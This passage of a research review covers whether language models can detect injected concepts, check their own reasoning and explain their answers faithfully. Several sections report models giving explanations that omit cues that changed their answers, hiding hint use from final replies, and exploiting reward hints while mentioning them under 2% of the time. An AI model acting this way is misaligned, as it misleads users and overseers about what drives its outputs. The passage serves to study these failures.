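| Finished model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

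The base model claimed to detect a thought roughly as often when there was none as when there was one, so its claims didn't indicate whether a thought was present. The finished model rarely claimed to detect one, but its claims were reliable.

The published versions of Olmo 3.1 32B show when this change happened. After imitation training, the model made such claims 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one, but after direct preference optimisation it made them 9.8 points more often. Macar and colleagues then trained copies of the imitation model. A copy trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies made the claims 14.4 points more often with an injection than without. Copies trained on the preferred replies alone, or on pairs with the labels swapped, did worse than chance. Preference data on any one subject was enough to give the model some ability to detect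 injections. The researchers don't know why learning from contrasts has this effect.

The researchers traced detection in Gemma to a two-stage mechanism. Using a tool that breaks a layer's computation into many small features, they found that a set of later features, called gates, makes the model answer "No" by default. Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond to certain disturbances, and together they suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their uninjected levels lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their injected levels into a run without an injection made the model falsely report detecting a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The base model largely lacked this pattern of suppression. The finished model detected injections best when it answered as the Assistant, and it made things up when the conversation became a story about characters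 called Alice and Bob.

The last row of the table shows the result of removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose by 53 percentage points, which suggests that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having noticed anything, though the model may only have become more willing to say yes. d′, which compares hits with false alarms, was about 1.8 after the change, and it would have been about the same before if the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, a rate low enough that several hundred trials could easily produce no false alarms. In that case, the model had become no better at telling injected trials from uninjected ones. The document used by Kulveit's team did more than encourage the model to say yes, since the probabilities they reported imply that d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2.

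False alarms matter most when real changes are rare. If researchers changed the internal states of the version without the refusal direction in one conversation out of 100, only about 8% of its claims to have noticed a change would be correct.

Macar and colleagues also trained a bias vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the output of one layer in every trial. On 100 new concepts, it raised the rate at which the model detected an injection by about 75 percentage points, and the rate at which it both detected the injection and identified the concept by 55, without causing false alarms. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it can't contain information about which trials include an injection. That information must come from the rest of the model, which supports the researchers' view that the vector mainly amplifies an existing ability.

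Training can also produce such reports in a model that hardly ever gives them. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B on 40 concepts, injecting each at only the last token of the prompt. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials, and it usually replied that an AI model couldn't detect thoughts. Afterwards, it named 17 of 20 new concepts at the lowest injection strength and 11 at the highest, with no false alarms in 60 trials. It claimed to detect 19 of the 20 at every strength, so stronger injections only made the concepts harder to name.

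The new concepts show that the model wasn't reciting a list. But it may have learned to translate activation patterns into words, much as a probe does, without representing those patterns as its own states. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained for the task because training may give them a special mechanism that is weak evidence of what models can generally do.

Post-training can make a model's reports about its internal states informative while also teaching it to withhold them. "I don't detect an injected thought" is sometimes a trained denial, much like "I don't have any opinions on that". It is better to compare the same model's reports with and without a known change, under several prompts, than to remove the post-training, because a base model's claims may be uninformative.

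### A push towards yes, or towards uncertainty

Injecting a concept might simply make a model say yes more often. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. This rules out a bias toward yes strong enough to change those answers, but the test could miss a weaker one.

*Introspection or entropy?* explains why. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 55. If the model starts with a 10% chance of saying yes to the detection question, the chance rises to 86%. If it starts with a 0.01% chance of saying yes when asked whether the Earth is flat, the chance rises to only 0.5%, and the count of yes answers will barely change. Comparing changes in the logarithm of the odds is fairer.

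The essay made this comparison in 14 open models and found that, on average, injection shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Individual models differed greatly, with large effects in both directions. Answers that were a confident "no" before injection tended to move towards "yes", while in several models confident "yes" answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" moved towards "no". The essay concludes that injection makes the model less certain of its usual answer. Once the model has said yes, the injected pattern makes it more likely to name the concept.

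Another test asked models whether they detected a specific concept. For example, a model might be asked whether it detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was either "oceans" or something unrelated, such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched. This is evidence against these models detecting the particular concept, but not against Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model detects only that something has happened.

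Lederman and Mahowald's controls give mixed evidence on whether Qwen detects injections or just tends to say yes. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself, which suggests a tendency to say yes to anything phrased like the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted this control differently, then concluded that their analysis was incomplete. At other layers, Qwen said yes to the detection question clearly more often than to the control questions. In one such setting, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time, but it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than either.

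Two further results suggest that a general loss of certainty doesn't explain the whole effect. In Lederman and Mahowald's models, injection in the middle layers raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the detection question but lowered it on plain questions whose answer was no. Kulveit's team found that random noise as strong as the concept pattern had almost no effect. However, uncertainty probably explains part of the effect. The same team found that the probability of "yes" also rose on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 on the detection question.

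Macar and colleagues tested a narrower explanation, that some concept patterns happen to point in a "yes" direction. If so, a pattern and its exact opposite shouldn't both trigger detection, but both did for 23.3% of the patterns they made by subtracting one easily detected concept from another. A single "yes" direction therefore can't be the full explanation. A loss of certainty is still possible, because a disturbance in either direction could weaken a default "No". The gates they found might work this way, so it would help to know whether injections also suppress them during unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Victor Godet in which a model detected injections above chance without having to answer yes or no, which a push towards "yes" can't explain.

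*Introspection or entropy?* describes the results from the 14 models as "very mixed". The effects differ so much by model, layer and wording that one striking success is little evidence about models in general.

### Altered activations or an unusual prompt

A model could also pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is unusual, whatever the cause. In the original trials, an injection was the only unusual event, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were always true together.

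Singh and colleagues separated them by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. They didn't change the activations directly in these trials. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of very few false alarms and a detection rate clearly above zero, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections.

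That mistake is partly excusable, since a model told that it is obsessed with bread has no accurate option. The researchers therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. Similarly, when Kulveit's team falsely told their model that they had retrained its weights, it detected the change about as well as when they correctly described an injection.

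Success with two options therefore doesn't show that a model can detect interference with its activations in particular, but Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the model has no self-knowledge. A person can notice that she is unusually anxious without knowing whether the cause is coffee or bad news, and a model might likewise represent its state without knowing what produced it. But a simple mechanism that responds to anything unusual would produce the same answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model has a state about another of its states, which Singh and colleagues' definition of introspection requires.

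The mechanism Macar and colleagues describe is compatible with such an alarm, and they call it anomaly detection. They show that the alarm has a definite structure and responds to many kinds of disturbance. Measuring the gates during gaslight trials would show whether an unusual prompt sets off the same alarm.

### What outsiders can't check

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, and Anthropic hasn't released the weights of its Claude models. Singh and colleagues note that they couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original model. Outsiders therefore can't verify the 20% success rate, compare changes in the odds on unrelated questions, or test whether Claude would confuse an injection with a strange prompt. They can only apply the method to other models, and those results, whether positive or negative, don't establish what Claude can do.

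The same limit affects the claim that introspection improves with general ability. Lindsey bases this suggestion on Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, but acknowledges that Claude models differ in many other ways, including their post-training. On Singh and colleagues' two-option version of the test, the much older Llama 3.1 70B did substantially better than Claude did on the original. Claims about open models are easier to check. Macar's team worked in an Anthropic programme and Lindsey advised them, but anyone with enough computing power can download Gemma and the team's code and repeat the experiments.

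### Altering a belief about cannabis

The concept of bread is much simpler than an opinion, and Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work for whole statements or preferences. An investigator with an open model could start with the factual claim that a legal market would raise tax revenue. In some trials, the investigator would push the model's internal state for this claim towards false. In others, they would write in the prompt that revenue would fall, and in the rest they would change nothing.

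The model would then pick which belief had changed from a shuffled list, with options such as revenue, road accidents, teenage use and no change. It would also report whether any change came from the prompt or from an intervention on its activations. A bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help it choose from the list, and neither would detecting that something was unusual without detecting which belief had changed. The investigator should repeat the test with different beliefs, in case the model tends to give the same wrong answer, such as "apple".

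The model would have to report that its belief had changed, not just that it now doubts revenue would rise, because it could reach that doubt by reconsidering the question in its altered state. Even then, it might be recognising a trace left by this kind of intervention, so the investigator would need to find the mechanism and test whether the model also uses it to notice changes of mind that occur without intervention.

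## Testing whether a model can check and explain its own reasoning

In the cannabis reply, the model gives three reasons for saying yes. Noticing whether one of those reasons is bad and knowing whether they actually led to the answer are separate abilities. A student can find a mistake in her algebra without knowing why she chose that method, and a man can know that he bought a car for its colour without seeing that this was a poor reason.

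### Reviewing an answer without help

In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their answers by rereading them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer and write down any problems, then answer again with the review in its prompt. The model was not told whether its first answer was right.

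Reviewing their own answers made the models less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, perhaps because the wrong options often looked relevant and being asked to review its answer made the model more likely to switch to one of them. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

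A little arithmetic shows why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. If a is its accuracy at the first attempt, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and s the share of right answers it spoils, a review changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)f − as.

If a model's accuracy is 95.5%, reviewing its answers helps only if f, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is more than 21 times s, the share of right answers it spoils. A model that spoils 2% of its right answers has to fix over 42% of its wrong ones to break even. It therefore has to tell which answers are already right, and its confidence is often a poor guide to that.

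### Models that learned to backtrack

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since produced models that revise their reasoning as they go. Training rewarded DeepSeek-R1 mainly for correct final answers, and the model learned to express uncertainty, backtrack from mistakes and try other strategies in its chain of thought.

However, much of this rechecking does not change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model had reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections after such a point confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That is still better than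 the losses Huang and colleagues found. Confirming a right answer is also the correct outcome, and the count leaves out mistakes a model fixed before its first answer.

The models were worse at judging when to stop, and they rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 couldn't control the length of its own reasoning, although each problem had a length beyond which more reasoning lowered accuracy. R1 did respond to difficulty in some ways, such as reasoning for longer about sentences that people find hard to process, but it apparently couldn't reliably detect when more reasoning had stopped helping.

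Tasks without a single right answer are harder to review. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task. Reflection raised the success rate, but 85% of 567 attempts repeated the original kind of failure. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. OpenAI's o4-mini fluently described the rule against copying an existing test question but still chose one. Forming an opinion about drug law is more like this task than like arithmetic, because the model has no final figure to check.

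### Whether checking text is metacognition

A model that corrects itself in a chain of thought is reading text, and it might read anyone else's text in the same way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. If the model reaches the right answer with probability P_user in one case and P_own in the other, its "blind spot" is

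1 − P_own / P_user.

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

These models could recognise the errors but seldom questioned them in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89%. Words like this are rare in the example replies that ordinary assistants learn from but very common in text from reasoning models. Training a model on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

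The models did much worse on their own text than on the user's, though they might have done better on their own if they had special access to their mistakes. But Tsui had planted the errors, so the models had made no real mistakes to detect from within. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

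The metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues mentions a sceptical view that models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text. The effect of "Wait" gives this view some support, since a word that usually comes before a correction was enough to produce one. Yet we would say that a person who checks her long division by rereading it is monitoring her own thinking, because the figures on the page are part of how she reaches the answer. A reasoning model that relies on its chain of thought is in a similar position. Its checking is metacognition in this modest sense, but it isn't introspection if another reader could do it equally well. An investigator could test this by giving the transcript to an equally capable model and seeing whether the original model still catches errors that the other misses.

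For the cannabis reply, the investigator could add a bad argument to the model's reasons: most people who use cannabis never try heroin, so legal cannabis would prevent heroin addiction. In another conversation, the user would offer the same argument. A model that can check its own reasoning should reject it in both conversations.

### Why people misreport their reasons

Even people often can't say what produced a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when asked. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had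 to name a detergent. Word pairs like this doubled the frequency of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice don't observe its cause. Such people name a plausible cause, using the same everyday theories they would use to explain a stranger's choice, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know exactly which pair she prefers and what she was thinking as she chose, even if she has no idea that its position affected her.

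These people may all have been sincere. Wilson and Dunn say in *Self-Knowledge* that such failures more often arise because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because people suppress unwelcome thoughts. A model may also give a false explanation without lying.

### The hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers usually can't observe everything that produced it, so they add one cause themselves and see whether the explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this in four steps:

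1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Have another model judge whether the explanation admits that the cue changed the answer. Repeating the cue isn't enough.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-3.5 with cues like these. The models often switched to the suggested answer and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the cue.

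Reasoning models acknowledge such influences more often. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. But every model's rate was close to zero when the user merely said "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", which is the cue most like a user disagreeing with a model's opinion.

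Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open reasoning models and collected 10,276 changed answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model.

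The table gives Young's results for five kinds of hint under two ways of judging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
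| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question includes the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the judge. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude judged that they had not presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. The models also admitted to social pressure less often than to rule-breaking. A user's politics is a social cue, so models may also fail to admit when it influences the opinions they give.

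Users may see even less than these rates suggest. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the models may not have been hiding anything.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the cue inside the chain of thought. For example, the researchers insert a note telling the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Such notes affect what the model writes, but its explanations give other reasons, even though the true one is in its chain of thought.

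A model that passes the hint test has admitted one known influence on its answer, but the rest of its explanation could still be false. In other tests, researchers shorten the model's reasoning or insert mistakes into it to see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports results from a comprehensive set of these tests.

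### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The hint test also becomes less useful as models get better at ignoring hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other models a question and the tested model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

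(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. This small advantage suggests that the explanations contain something an outsider couldn't supply from the question and answer alone. The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes a study in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at reporting how heavily it weighed different factors in a decision.

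The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, but the second choice shows that something else was guiding the model.

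### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its actual computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One path through the network estimates the total at about 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95.

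When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Its mistake resembles that of the students who said they had chosen Tide because their mothers used it, since both explanations are reasonable guesses about how someone would get that answer.

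A chain of thought can report the steps a model actually took, but it can also report invented steps that look the same on the page. When a model needed the square root of 0.64, its written working matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. But when the same model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4, it worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. The method used to trace these steps captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so it can't yet check a page of reasoning about drug policy.

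### How rewards affect explanations

Preference tuning can discourage a model from admitting an influence. A rater who sees only one reply can't know that the model would have answered differently without the professor's opinion, and may prefer a confident argument to an admission that the opinion changed the answer. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score both kinds of reply, and it strongly preferred those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for the reward models that developers use. If those reward models share the preference, the effect could be large. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, a model's disclosure rate would fall from 50% to 12% under the formula for preference tuning.

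Outcome-based training rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't push the model to make the text before that answer look tidy. Writing down the professor's opinion may also help the model judge how much weight the opinion deserves. But this training doesn't reward honesty either. Chen and colleagues found that it improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn rewards, their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

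The details of training seem to matter more than the size of the model. In Young's test of two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ had a disclosure rate of 56.3% and OLMo 3.1 had a rate of 81.0%. Mayne and colleagues examined the published stages of Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during post-training, so preference tuning doesn't always cause a lasting loss of faithfulness.

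### A hint test for the cannabis reply

Many models change their answers when a user states her politics, so an investigator can use her politics as the cue. The test needs several hundred contested questions. In a hypothetical example, the investigator asks a model 300 of them, then repeats them in new conversations in which the user says she is a committed conservative. The model's answer switches to the conservative side on 60 questions, and 15 of those 60 explanations cite her politics as an influence, a disclosure rate of 25%.

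Some of the 60 verdicts would have changed by chance. If 12 change in the same direction when the user says she owns a dog instead of stating her politics, her politics probably changed only about 48. The corrected admission rate is then 15/48, or 31%, assuming none of the admissions came from the chance cases.

The investigator should also count how often the model reports an influence when its verdict did not change. For one of Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced. A model that attributes every verdict to the user's politics would get a perfect disclosure rate without any knowledge of its own reasoning.

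The judge needs strict instructions, because a reply such as "as a conservative, you may worry about public order" mentions the user's politics without disclosing that they changed the verdict. The judge should assess the chain of thought and the final reply separately. Even an honest model may find it hard to tell whether the label changed its verdict, because it has no memory of the conversation without the label and has to work out what it would have said to someone else.

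### Justifying an opinion without knowing its cause

Perhaps none of this matters if the model's reasons are good. Sound arguments can support an opinion that began with upbringing or training. A voter reading the model's reply mainly needs to know whether prohibition punishes people for a minor harm, and she can investigate that without knowing anything about the model's activations.

This is a fair defence of the reply as advice, but explanations also serve other purposes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that what an explanation has to disclose depends on its purpose and the rules that apply to it. One of its examples is the notice a bank sends to explain a decision against a customer. Someone refused a loan needs the reasons that actually counted against him, because a list of other good reasons won't tell him what to change.

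If the model holds its opinion for the reasons it gives, those reasons should help to sustain the opinion, even if they didn't produce it. To test this, an investigator can ask the model how far its confidence would fall if a legal market raised no revenue, then show it strong evidence that such a market would raise none. If its confidence falls from 80% to about the level it predicted, revenue was probably one of its reasons. If it accepts the evidence but offers a new reason and stays at 80%, and does the same when it loses each of its other reasons, something else is sustaining the opinion.
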